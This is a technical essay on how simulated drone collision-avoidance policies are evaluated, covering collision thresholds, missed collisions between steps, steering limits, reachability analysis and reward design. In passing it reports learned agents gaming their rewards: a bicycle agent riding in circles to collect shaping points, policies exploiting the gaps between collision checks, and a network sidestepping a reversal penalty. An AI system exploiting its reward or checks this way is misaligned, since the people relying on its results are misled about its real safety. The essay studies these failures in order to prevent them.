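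If the distances are in metres, a pass at 24.78 is well outside the small-drone cylinder, so it is a respectable result between small drones. Near a crewed aircraft at the same height, both that pass and the planner's 38.70 would be NMACs. The collision threshold would also be too small there, because simulators usually measure from centre to centre. The crewed aircraft in the estimates that Underhill and colleagues cite have wingspans of up to 111 feet. Half of that is 17 metres, so a small drone 20 metres from the centre of such an aircraft could be about 3 metres from its wing tip without the simulator recording a collision.

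### Collisions between two checks

The simplest way to detect a collision is to measure the distance between aircraft once per simulated step, but this can miss collisions between fast aircraft. Suppose a simulator checks once a second and counts any distance under 20 metres as a collision. If two drones close at 40 metres per second and pass 12 metres apart, the simulator can miss the collision because it happens between checks.

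Seen from one drone, the other moves along a straight line that cuts through a circle of 20 metres' radius. The stretch inside the circle is

2 × √(20² − 12²) = 32 metres

The checks are 40 metres apart along this line. If the timing is random, a check falls inside the circle in 32 passes out of 40. The simulator records nothing in the other 8, or one pass in five.

With a smaller, more realistic threshold, the simulator misses more collisions. At 50 feet, it misses about a quarter of passes through the exact centre. At 1 metre, the distance at which small drones touch, it misses 95% of them. A policy that can choose its speed might learn to fly faster, because the simulator records fewer collisions when the aircraft spends less time inside the circle.

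Recorded minimum distances are also too large. The pass at 12 metres can be recorded as anything up to √(12² + 20²), or 23.3 metres. This error may be harmless for reMARL, but nobody can tell without its speed and step length. If its drones and obstacles fly at 10 metres per second and it checks distances once a second, two that meet head-on close by 20 metres per step. The true distance for a recorded 24.78 metres could then be as low as 22.7 metres, which is still above the threshold. At a closing speed of 40 metres per second, it could be as low as 14.6 metres.

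The remedy is cheap. If p is the position of one aircraft relative to the other at the start of a step, and v its relative velocity, the two are closest after

t* = −(p · v) / |v|²

seconds, and their distance is then |p + v·t*|. When t* falls within the step, the simulator should compare this distance with the threshold. The result is exact as long as both fly straight during the step. Weinert and colleagues warn that their smaller cylinder makes missed events more likely, and they accept interpolation between one-second updates as a solution.

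The NMAC rate also depends on the denominator. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* defines the probability of an NMAC as the share of time steps that violate the limits. A 100-second encounter with a 2-second NMAC scores 2% on this measure, whereas a count by encounter would record it as one NMAC.

### Errors in position

A simulator has the exact position of every aircraft, but a real drone has only an estimate. Bagnall and colleagues use a horizontal accuracy of about 2.5 metres for a cheap GPS chip. When two drones exchange GPS positions, their combined error can reach 5 metres, which is more than reMARL's margin of 4.78 metres. Independent errors partly cancel, so a more typical combined error is 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5 metres, which would leave 1.2 metres of the margin.

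Vinogradov and colleagues build such errors into the volume. Each drone gets a circle whose radius is the sum of half its width, its position error and the distance it can fly before its next report. For a drone 1 metre wide, flying at 10 metres per second and reporting once a second, with a position error of 5.7 metres (a limit that GPS meets 99.7% of the time in the best conditions), the radius is 0.5 + 5.7 + 10 = 16.2 metres. Two such drones need to stay 32.4 metres apart. Weinert and colleagues deliberately keep the cylinder fixed and put the sensor errors into the simulation instead. Their method is better for comparing systems because the definition of an NMAC stays the same, but Vinogradov's gives a drone a distance it can use in flight.

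The main industry standard does not define a well-clear volume between small drones, so Bagnall and colleagues calculated the smallest usable one from GPS error. It measured 167 feet horizontally by 50 feet vertically with a cheap GPS chip, and 113 by 34 feet with a better one. They based the vertical figures on GPS height error, then calculated the horizontal figures using the proportions of the small-drone NMAC.

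Enlarging the volume further to add a generous safety margin can make avoidance less effective. In one simulation, DAIDALUS, NASA's reference avoidance software, steered around a volume of a given radius after detecting the intruder at 656 feet. With a radius of 100 feet, there were 4.4% as many small-drone NMACs as without avoidance, compared with 25.1% for a radius of 200 feet. A likely reason is that the software often can't find a way around the larger volume at such short range. The test design may also explain part of the difference, because the larger volumes were tested with more widely spaced encounters, in which a bad manoeuvre can cause an NMAC that would not otherwise have happened.

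### Circles and height

A circle is enough in reMARL because its world is two-dimensional. In three dimensions, a circle that ignores height would count a drone passing 100 metres overhead as a collision. A sphere accounts for height but treats 10 metres above the same as 10 metres to the side. Aircraft are wider than they are tall, so they touch at a greater distance side by side than one above the other. The standard volumes are all wider than they are tall, too. The experts whom Weinert and colleagues consulted also preferred a low cylinder because it should make it easier to stack drones at different heights.

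Height is harder to measure than horizontal position. Bagnall and colleagues assume that a cheap chip's vertical error is 2.7 times its horizontal error, or 6.7 metres (22 feet), which is more than the 15 feet of vertical separation in the small-drone NMAC definition. Weinert and colleagues cite a study in which the barometric and satellite-based altitudes reported by the same aircraft differed by 9 to 500 feet. Two drones that use different kinds of altitude may therefore appear to be separated when they are not. This problem occurred in Bagnall's flight tests, where one transmitter broadcast its altitude above sea level instead of the satellite-based altitude.

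The cylinder also does not cover every danger. A drone hovering 5 metres directly above another is outside it, but the air from its rotors may still push the lower drone down.

### What "no threshold violations" means

"No threshold violations" means that, each time the simulator checked, the policy had kept the recorded centres of the aircraft more than a chosen distance apart in the encounters tested. This is evidence that the policy has learned the task. It is evidence about contact only if there is also an estimate of how often a violation ends in contact, and Huang and colleagues give none for their circle of 20.

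With a standard volume, encounter tests can give a rough upper bound on the collision rate. If a policy flies 1,000 independent encounters without a small-drone NMAC, its true NMAC rate is probably below 0.3% (with 95% confidence). If one in ten NMACs ended in contact, the contact rate would be below about one in 3,300 encounters. An operator whose drones have 100 such encounters a day could still see a contact every month or so. If the policy's rare failures are all direct hits, the bound is ten times higher, or about two contacts a week.

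## What limits on steering allow and rule out

Whether a drone can stay outside the collision threshold depends on how sharply it can turn and brake. A simulator's designers choose these abilities too, by setting an action limit, which bounds what a policy may command in one step. In reMARL, the limit is a 45-degree change of heading.

A limit in degrees per step has no physical meaning unless the length of the step and the speed of the aircraft are also given. A drone turning 45 degrees per step reverses its course in four seconds if each step lasts one second, but turns through more than a full circle every second if each step lasts a tenth of a second. The unmanned versions of ACAS X avoid this ambiguity by issuing turns as target rates in degrees per second, as Katz and colleagues explain.

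### Turn rate, bank and radius

To turn at constant speed and height, an aircraft tilts its lift to one side. An aeroplane banks its wings, and a multirotor tilts its whole body. The vertical part of the lift still has to carry the weight, so a tilt of φ leaves a sideways acceleration of g·tan φ, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At speed v, the turn rate ω (in radians per second) and the turn radius R are

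ω = g·tan φ / v

R = v / ω = v² / (g·tan φ)

An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second must bank about 58 degrees and produce lift of nearly twice its weight to turn at 45 degrees per second, which gives a turn radius of 25 metres. If it banks 30 degrees at the same speed, it turns at only about 16 degrees per second, with a radius of 71 metres.

The bank needed to turn 45 degrees per step varies widely:

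| Speed | 1-second step | 0.5-second step | 0.1-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 22° | 39° | 76° |
| 10 m/s | 39° | 58° | 83° |
| 20 m/s | 58° | 73° | 86° |

reMARL's limit could therefore describe a gentle turn or an impossible one. At 5 metres per second, the speed in MACA, one-second steps need a bank of only 22 degrees. The 86 degrees in the last cell would take lift of 16 times the aircraft's weight.

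Hu, Yang and colleagues (2021) gave their learned policies similar freedom in *Obstacle Avoidance for UAS in Continuous Action Space Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A drone flying at 20 metres per second could change its heading by up to 30 degrees per step. In one experiment, the policy could also choose a new speed every second, anywhere from 0 to 40 metres per second. Going from 0 to 40 in one second takes an acceleration of about 4 g. The policies resolved over 99% of conflicts, but some of that success may depend on manoeuvres that no delivery drone can fly. Hu and colleagues concede that sharp turns are usually undesirable in practice, and suggest penalising them in future work.

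### How early a turn has to begin

Suppose a fixed obstacle lies dead ahead at a distance D, and the aircraft must pass at least d away from it. Put the aircraft at the origin, flying along the x-axis, and let it turn left as tightly as it can. It now follows a circle of radius R with its centre at (0, R), while the obstacle is at (D, 0). The centre is √(D² + R²) from the obstacle, so the aircraft's closest distance to the obstacle is √(D² + R²) − R. Setting this equal to d gives

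D = √(2Rd + d²)

For a threshold of 20 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, the results are:

| | Simulated aircraft (45° a second) | Aircraft with a 30° bank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn radius | 25 m | 71 m |
| Latest turn, fixed obstacle | 38 m | 57 m |
| Latest turn, intruder head-on at 20 m/s | 66 m | 108 m |

(The last row comes from solving the same geometry numerically for an intruder that flies straight on.)

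A turn that starts between 38 and 57 metres from the obstacle is early enough in the simulator but too late in the air. The difference is only about one second of flight, but a policy that has learned to turn at 40 metres will turn too late in the air. If the aircraft with the 30-degree bank starts its turn at 38 metres, it passes 9 metres from the obstacle instead of 20.

The simulated aircraft may need even less than 38 metres. In Hu's simulator, the new heading is the old heading plus the action, so the aircraft changes direction instantly and then flies straight. With a 45-degree jump, it can clear the obstacle from 28 metres. A real aircraft also takes time to roll into its bank, and at 20 metres per second, each half-second of rolling or control delay can add up to 10 metres to the distance it needs.

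### Unavoidable collision states

Once the obstacle is closer than D, an aircraft that can only turn will break the threshold whatever it does. It is in an unavoidable collision state, a situation from which no permitted action prevents a collision. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, defines the set of all such states as

X_ric = { x(0) : for every sequence of actions there is a time t > 0 at which x(t) is in X_obs }

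where x(t) is the state at time t and X_obs is the set of states that count as collisions. His simplest example is a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, 2 metres from a large wall. It has not hit anything yet, but nothing it can do will help.

The set grows quickly with speed, because stopping distance and turn radius both rise with the square of speed. It can also extend far from any obstacle. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane flying into a cave with a network of corridors, where a crash may be certain long before it happens. If entering the cave makes a crash certain, the set includes every state inside it and every state outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid flying in. *Inevitable collision states* extends the idea to moving obstacles, whose dynamics also affect which states make a collision unavoidable.

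Whether a collision is unavoidable from a given state depends on the action limit. A looser limit permits every manoeuvre that a tighter one does, so loosening it can remove unavoidable collision states but cannot add any. A simulator with an unrealistically loose limit therefore has too few of these states, and a policy trained in it can learn to fly through states that are safe in simulation but would make a collision unavoidable for the real aircraft.

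### The two-aircraft game

When the intruder is moving, the outcome depends on both aircraft. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) treats the encounter as a game between an evader that tries to stay more than a distance d away and a pursuer that tries to get closer than that. Both fly in two dimensions at constant speed, and each has a maximum turn rate.

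Only the relative position and heading matter, so three numbers describe the state. If the evader is at the origin and flies along the x-axis, and the pursuer is at (x, y) with heading θ, then

dx/dt = −vₑ + vₚ·cos θ + ωₑ·y

dy/dt = vₚ·sin θ − ωₑ·x

dθ/dt = ωₚ − ωₑ

Here v is speed and ω is turn rate, with e for the evader and p for the pursuer.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for finding the states from which the pursuer can force a collision. It gives every state a value V, which is the smallest margin (distance minus d) that will occur over the next τ seconds if both sides play perfectly. The calculation works backward from the end of the game:

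1. With no time left, V is simply the present margin, m = √(x² + y²) − d.
2. To add a short interval, take each state and work out where every pair of turn rates would lead. The evader picks the turn rate that leads to the highest V, knowing that the pursuer will respond with the one that makes it lowest.
3. The new V is either that result or the present margin, whichever is smaller, because a collision now still counts if the aircraft separate later.
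4. Repeat until the set of states with V ≤ 0 stops growing.

As the interval shrinks to nothing, these steps become the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation,

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − m } = 0

where H is the rate at which V changes along the flight paths when both sides choose their best turn rates. The states with V ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable set*. ACAS X uses the same kind of backward calculation, but it averages over random movements of the intruder, whereas this one assumes the worst.

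The turn rates appear only as multipliers in the equations of motion, so the best choice at almost every moment is to turn left or right at the maximum rate. A higher limit for the evader raises V and shrinks the set. If engineers compute the set for a limit of 45 degrees a second but the aircraft can turn at only 16, the set omits states in which the aircraft can no longer avoid a collision.

When the two aircraft are identical, the game has an exact solution. Mitchell and colleagues compared their result with about 240,000 points on the boundary of that solution, and the average error was less than 3% of a grid cell. They then applied the method to about 1,600 cases of real high-altitude traffic over northern California and Nevada, with a threshold of five nautical miles. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

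Assuming a worst-case pursuer is pessimistic, since few intruders try to cause a collision. Molloy, Perez and Williams (2020) go further in *An Optimal Bearing-Only-Information Strategy for Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, letting the intruder change direction instantly while the evading aircraft has a limited turn rate. Their strategy needs only the direction to the intruder, not its distance. A state from which the evader cannot guarantee escape in such a game may be easy to escape when the intruder flies straight. But if V is positive and the model is right, the evader can escape whatever the intruder does.

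### Learned reachable sets for more aircraft

Like the table in ACAS X, the grid soon becomes too large as dimensions are added. With three dimensions and 81 values along each, it has about 530,000 cells. Three vehicles in absolute coordinates need nine dimensions, which would take 1.5 × 10¹⁷ cells at the same resolution. Mitchell and colleagues found computation in four or five dimensions slow but feasible.

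DeepReach (2021) replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V. Training checks the network at random states and corrects it wherever the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation doesn't hold. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that this penalises underestimates and overestimates of V equally. An underestimate only makes the aircraft overcautious, but an overestimate can label a lost state as safe.

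Givens and colleagues' method, ConDR, pushes the network's errors towards caution. The formula for the network's V subtracts a positive number from the present margin, so V can never exceed that margin. Training aims to satisfy a slightly stricter version of the equation, with a safety margin ε, so that errors smaller than ε stay on the safe side. An extra term keeps the network from labelling every state unsafe, as it did when trained with only the one-sided penalty. Givens and colleagues proved that the exact solution of the stricter equation is never above the true V and at most ε·τ below it. In the two-aircraft game, ε was 0.02, the time horizon 1 and the threshold 0.25, so that solution is at most 0.02 below the true V, or 8% of the threshold.

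They tested the learned sets in simulated flights, in which an aircraft flew its normal course until V fell to zero and then took the best escape according to the network. The collision rates were:

| | No avoidance | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 numbers | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, 6 numbers | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three cooperating vehicles, 9 numbers | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
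| Quadrotor and a cylinder, 13 numbers | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The first two rows describe the same game against a learned pursuer, first in relative coordinates and then in absolute ones. Every flight in them began in a state that the exact solution had confirmed as safe, so each collision was avoidable. The three redundant numbers in the absolute coordinates raised ConDR's collision rate from 0.4% to 7.8%, which is a bad sign for swarms. No exact solution exists for the other two rows, so some of those flights may have begun in states where a collision was unavoidable.

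The proof covers the exact solution of the stricter equation, not the trained network. Givens and colleagues measured the network's errors at 200,000 random points and derived a bound that holds, with 99.9% confidence, for 99% of the state space. Their theorem requires a bound that holds everywhere, so they do not call the result a formal certificate. The remaining 1% could lie along the boundary between safe and lost states, where an error matters most.

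In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) replace the random points with a solver that either proves a bound for the whole region or returns a counterexample to use in further training. As far as they know, theirs was the first method to give sound guarantees for learned reachable sets of continuous systems.

Both kinds of guarantee depend on the model having the right limits. Givens and colleagues also tested a faster pursuer and a slower evader than the network assumed. Collision rates held steady until the mismatch was about as large as the margin ε, so a margin of 0.02 covered an error of around 2% in both speeds. The largest margin they tried was 0.10, and larger margins made the sets less accurate. An error in turn rate of nearly a factor of three, such as 45 degrees a second instead of 16, is far outside this range.

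### What a multirotor loses if it may not brake

Constant speed is a common assumption in these games. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) adopts it "for simplicity", and Molloy and colleagues regard the details of an aircraft's performance as secondary in the last moments before a collision. The assumption suits an aeroplane, which stalls if it flies too slowly, so *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), a method for coordinating several aircraft, restricts its instructions to speeds a winged aircraft can fly.

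A multirotor can stop instead of turning. Tilting backward by φ decelerates it at g·tan φ, the same acceleration that the tilt would give it in a turn. Ignoring air resistance, its stopping distance is v²/(2g·tan φ), which is half its turn radius R. To stop at a distance d from an obstacle, it must begin braking at a distance of R/2 + d. When R is less than 4d, this is shorter than the √(2Rd + d²) that a turn requires.

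With a 30-degree tilt and a threshold of 20 metres, the distances are:

| | Brake | Turn past a small obstacle | Turn away from a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 29 m | 33 m | 38 m |
| 20 m/s | 55 m | 57 m | 91 m |

A ban on braking is therefore a minor handicap when a single small obstacle is in the way, and if the threshold is much smaller, swerving is far better than stopping. The ban is a serious handicap when the aircraft faces a wall or when obstacles on both sides leave no room to turn. Slowing down also allows a tighter turn afterward, because halving the speed cuts the turning radius to a quarter.

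In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) computed an ACAS X policy for avoiding other aircraft only by speeding up or slowing down along a fixed route, as some developers had proposed for air taxis. They compared policies by risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. In encounters based on nine months of US radar data, the speed policy's risk ratios were 6 to 69 times as high as those of policies that allowed turns, climbs or descents. In a second set of encounters, it also raised three to four times as many alerts.

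In a head-on encounter at the same height, slowing down only delays the collision. An aircraft overtaking a slower one may not be able to slow down in time, and one with a faster aircraft behind it may not be able to get away.

The rest may be due more to how gently the aircraft could brake. For passenger comfort, the policy could change speed at only 0.0625 g, about a ninth of what a multirotor achieves with a 30-degree tilt. At that rate, an aircraft takes about 22 seconds to fall 500 feet behind its planned position. A multirotor braking from 20 metres per second with a 30-degree tilt takes about 9 seconds. The policy also needed a finer grid for speed, so the researchers computed it in steps of 10 seconds instead of one to keep the table from becoming too large.

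Multirotors with more freedom to maneuver achieve better results. In *Multi-rotor aircraft collision avoidance using partially observable Markov decision processes*, Mueller (2016) extended ACAS X to use horizontal accelerations. The extended system's largest deviations from course matched those of the best alternative, a planner that recalculates its path throughout the flight. It kept slightly less separation but needed less than half the change in velocity. Katz and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their 2025 review that speed changes have limited benefit in the short time available for collision avoidance, and may be more useful for keeping aircraft apart earlier.

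The review's conclusion is well founded for air taxis on fixed routes, and braking alone cannot resolve a head-on encounter. But the conclusion is weak evidence that a small multirotor does not need to brake among obstacles or crossing traffic. In the 2022 study, adding speed instructions to turns and climbs raised the modelled probability of an NMAC by 44%, because pilots might follow only the speed instruction. An autopilot can follow all three at once, which removes this disadvantage, and the study accepts that speed changes could then make flight safer.

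Fixing the altitude may well reduce safety more than fixing the speed, and reMARL fixes both. For an aircraft that was hovering when the encounter began, the study found a risk ratio of 0.209 with speed changes, 0.172 with turns and 0.028 with climbs and descents.

An aircraft limited to constant speed also cannot speed up to avoid a collision. *Safety-Critical Control of Nonholonomic Vehicles in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles* (2023) shows that a vehicle that is too slow compared with a moving obstacle may have no safe heading, in which case it has to speed up.

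Learned reachability methods no longer need to assume that aircraft fly at constant speed. In *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026), the evader slows as it turns, by up to a third in the tightest turn. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a ten-dimensional game in which an evader can stop or fly at up to twice the speed of its two pursuers. In simulated games, the learned pursuers caught an evader steered by a conventional planner 88% of the time and the learned evader 42% of the time.

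### Tight and loose limits

The usual argument for a tight steering limit, and the one Huang and colleagues give, is that it makes flight smoother. Smooth flight saves energy and puts less strain on the aircraft. A tight limit should also help a policy transfer to a real drone, because the drone can carry out the commands.

Limiting the turn in each step doesn't ensure a smooth path. A policy can still command a 45-degree left turn in one step and a 45-degree right turn in the next. To follow that path at 20 metres per second with one-second steps, the aircraft would have to roll from a 58-degree bank on one side to the same bank on the other within a fraction of a second. To prevent this, designers have to limit how quickly the turn rate can change or penalise such reversals in the reward.

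A tight steering limit rules out escapes that the aircraft could physically make. Suppose a drone can turn at 45 degrees per second but its policy may use only 16, and its sensor first detects obstacles at 50 metres. At 20 metres per second, the drone needs 38 metres to avoid a fixed obstacle if it turns at its full rate, but 57 metres under the policy's limit, so the policy can't avoid an obstacle that the drone could. A safety filter that has to respect the same limit may also have no safe action available.

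A steering limit tighter than the aircraft's real ability causes collisions in the simulator that the aircraft could have avoided, so the designers see the problem and the safety claim errs on the side of caution. A limit that is too loose lets the simulated aircraft avoid collisions that the real one could not, and the designers don't see the problem until the drone flies. A tighter limit is therefore safer when the aircraft's performance is uncertain, for example because its load varies. When the performance is well known, it is better to set the hard limit at what the aircraft can sustain, in degrees per second and metres per second squared, and to discourage sharp manoeuvres with a small penalty. The policy can then fly smoothly almost all the time and still turn or brake as hard as possible in an emergency, provided that this penalty is small compared with the penalty for a collision.

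## What the reward teaches the policy

The people who write the reward decide how much more heavily to penalize a collision than a sharp turn. They can discourage collisions in several ways. A *penalty* takes away points when something bad happens. *Reward shaping* adds points for signs of progress, such as getting closer to the target, to guide learning before the drone has ever reached it. A *constraint* sets a limit, for example on how often the drone may collide, and no amount of reward elsewhere makes up for exceeding it.

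Papers do not always distinguish between penalties and hard constraints. Huang and colleagues write that r_collide, a factor of 0 or 1 in reMARL's reward, ensures a "hard constraint" on the distance to obstacles. But it only changes the drone's reward, so it works as a penalty.

### A penalty sets a price

Suppose the reward function deducts 10 points for a collision, and a short cut between two obstacles earns 0.2 points more than the way around. If the probability of a collision in the gap is p, the short cut scores 0.2 − 10p points more on average, which is positive whenever p is below 2%. At a risk of 1.9%, a perfectly trained policy takes the short cut every time and has about 19 collisions in 1,000 flights.

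Published rewards contain trade-offs of this size between time and collision risk. In CMRL, the single-drone system by Hong and colleagues, the drone loses 10 points for a collision and also receives small penalties ten times a second. One of these penalties is 0.01 times the logarithm of the horizontal distance to the goal in metres. If this is the natural logarithm, a drone about 7 metres from the goal loses 0.2 points per second, so a shortcut that saves one second there is worth taking if it adds less than about 2 percentage points to the collision risk.

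The calculation ignores the rewards and penalties the drone would have received had it not crashed. If a reward function gives points for every step of good flying, a crash also forfeits the points from the remaining steps, so the total loss is larger. In CMRL, arrival earns no points and almost every step is penalized, so a crash spares the drone the remaining penalties and the total loss is slightly less than 10 points. Leaving the permitted flight area carries exactly the same penalty as a crash, so a policy that has to do one or the other has no reason to prefer leaving.

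A higher penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero. To make the same short cut unattractive at a risk of one in a million, the penalty for a collision would have to be 200,000 points. The network would then learn from outcomes that are nearly always close to zero but, very rarely, enormous, which makes its estimates unreliable. It may also learn to do nothing. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number does not change the best policy, so only their ratios matter here.

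### How designers choose the costs in ACAS X

ACAS X sets penalties in the same way. Katz and colleagues list a high penalty for a collision, a lower one for an alert, and others for strengthening or reversing an instruction. The lower penalties discourage unnecessary alerts, which tire pilots and make them trust the system less.

In a simplified example in the review, these penalties make it best to issue no instruction just before a collision, when neither a climb nor a descent can prevent it any more. An alert would add a penalty and gain nothing. That is the right choice if the model is correct, but a person might want the aircraft to try anyway, in case the model is wrong about what the aircraft can do.

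The developers set the penalty for a collision by tuning it, not by calculating what a collision is worth. They spent 15 months simulating encounters, measuring the rates of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and alerts, and adjusting the logic by hand or with an optimiser. Because each round of simulation takes a lot of computation, they could also use a surrogate model, a statistical estimate of how the system would perform with penalties they had not yet tried. Regulators, manufacturers and pilot associations settled the balance between NMACs and alerts partly by negotiation.

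Some requirements were not included in the optimisation, so ACAS X adds further penalties in flight, for example to prevent instructions to descend near the ground. When another aircraft has sent a message such as "Do Not Climb", a large penalty rules out any climb.

### Tuning the reward of a learned system

Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, tried the same approach on a neural network. The network estimates Q-values for nine actions, which combine climbing, descending or neither with turning left, turning right or neither. An NMAC carries a penalty of 1 point, and the researchers tuned three smaller penalties, for alerting, for reversing a manoeuvre and for ending an alert. Without the penalty for ending an alert, the network could avoid the reversal penalty by stopping the alert for one step and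 then issuing the opposite manoeuvre.

For each set of costs, the researchers trained three networks, because random starting values and training samples can change a network's behaviour. They ran each network through 50,000 simulated encounters, half of which would have ended in an NMAC without avoidance, and scored it against ACAS Xu. An optimiser then proposed new costs, though they sometimes overrode it.

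The score gave alerts a weight of 80% and NMACs only 5%, because many of the networks alerted in nearly every encounter to avoid NMACs. Even with this small weight, an NMAC rate far above that of ACAS Xu carried a large penalty, because the score squared the ratio of each rate to the ACAS Xu rate. The winning set had about six times as many NMACs as ACAS Xu during tuning and lost most of its points on them.

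Tuning reduced the penalty for an alert from 0.01 to 0.0007. If the network receives this penalty at every step of a manoeuvre, as the description suggests, the total for a 20-step manoeuvre was 0.2 before tuning, so the manoeuvre was worth making only if it reduced the probability of an NMAC by at least 20 percentage points. After tuning, a reduction of 1.4 percentage points was enough.

| | Encounters with an NMAC | With an alert | With a reversal |
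|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original costs | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network, tuned costs | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning removed 61% of the NMACs, but the network still had about 2.4 times as many as ACAS Xu. The true gap may be larger, because Cone and colleagues measured these rates on the same encounters they used for tuning.

Their most worrying result is that the same reward can produce very different policies. Three networks trained with one of the five best sets of penalties alerted in 19%, 92% and 32% of encounters. The researchers rejected that set for this reason, but a team that trains only one network per reward would not notice the problem.

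The effect of a penalty in the reward also depends on the training encounters. About 40% of them led to an NMAC if the ownship did nothing, compared with about 1% of the first 50,000 encounters in the full test set. An alert can be worth its penalty when the rate is 40% but not when it is 1%, and Cone and colleagues suspect that this is why so many of their networks alerted all the time.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

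A drone that gets points only on arrival may fly thousands of episodes before it earns any. Designers therefore add points for progress, but a program can learn to collect these without reaching the goal. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected points on one half of the circle and lost none on the other.

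Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot cause this. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, for example the distance to the target with a minus sign. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Over a whole flight through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra points add up to

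[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks toward zero in a long flight if γ is below 1. In a flight that ends, it disappears if the designer sets Φ to zero in every final state. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the flight started. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

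The paper also shows that this form is necessary. Any other reward added for moving between states can change the best policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The rule that Φ must be zero in final states is easy to overlook. Suppose γ is 1, Φ is minus the distance to the target in metres, and the programmers forget the rule. A drone that starts 100 metres from the target and crashes 10 metres short of it gets 90 points of shaping reward. A drone that starts at the same distance and hovers safely at 50 metres until time runs out gets 50. With a collision penalty of 10, the crash still scores 30 points more than hovering.

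### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, shaping keeps the best policy for the original reward, whether or not that policy is safe. If the original reward makes a shortcut worthwhile at a 1.9% risk of collision, the shaped reward does too.

The theorem also does not determine which policy training will reach. Shaping preserves the gaps between policies' values, even for imperfect policies, but a network may still end up with a bad one. For Q-learning with a table, shaping has the same effect as starting each entry for a state s at Φ(s) instead of zero. Φ(s) then serves as a first guess, which can speed up learning if it is good and slow it down if it is misleading.

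Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended both results to several learners. With more than one drone there may be no single best policy, so they look at Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no drone can do better by changing only its own. If the other drones' policies stay fixed, each drone faces a one-drone problem, to which the theorem applies. Its best reply is therefore the same with and without shaping, and so are the equilibria.

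Shaping can still change which equilibrium the drones reach, as Devlin and Kudenko showed in experiments. Two drones meeting head-on can both learn to turn right or both learn to turn left, and shaping may make one of these outcomes more likely.

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) points out that the earlier proofs also require a state's potential to stay constant over time. If designers adjust Φ during training, the sum cancels only if each step subtracts exactly the value that the previous step added.

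The discount factor in the formula is just as important. Naeem and Haque (2026), in *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, leave it out because it is almost 1. Each step then earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the total over a long flight is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)·[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The second term can be as large as the potential itself, even though the factor 1 − γ is only 0.01 for γ = 0.99. The sum in brackets runs over the whole flight, and the weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the term is a weighted average of the potential over all future states. If Φ is minus the distance to the target in metres, a drone that spends most of its flight about 50 metres away loses up to 50 points. This is a strong incentive to hurry when the penalty for a collision is 10 points. If the potential were instead higher in open space,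 the same mistake would reward the drone for staying there, so the effect is not always dangerous, but the theorem no longer applies in either case.

### What reMARL's reward pays for

reMARL's reward also contains a function called Φ, the height of its potential field, but the contour term is not shaping of this kind. It pays for the steepness of the field along the path, not for the difference between two states, so nothing cancels. Flying where the field is steep becomes part of the goal.

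At speed v and a distance d beyond the safety distance d_safe, the slope is 2v/d³, and the contour term pays half its square for each metre of path:

½ · (2v/d³)² = 2v²/d⁶

The reward falls with the sixth power of distance, so it is 2⁶ = 64 times as large at d_safe as at twice that distance. It therefore draws the drone towards the obstacle until the drone reaches d_safe. Inside that distance the drone receives no reward, but it also receives no penalty, and the field has no slope to guide it back out.

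The contour term can't fully explain why reMARL's closest pass to an obstacle was 24.78, compared with 38.70 for the planner, because the planner optimises only that term.

The reward for steepness may not matter much. With the values from E2CoPre, a speed of 10 metres per second and a d_safe of 20 metres, flying 10 metres along the steepest ring earns about 0.00003 points, while the bonus for staying on course is up to 1 point per step. The ratio between the two depends on the unit of length because of the sixth power. If the simulator measured distance in units of 100 metres instead of metres, the same stretch would earn a million times as much, or about 31 points. Without the unit and d_safe, nobody can tell whether the reward for steepness dominates the total reward or is too small to affect it.

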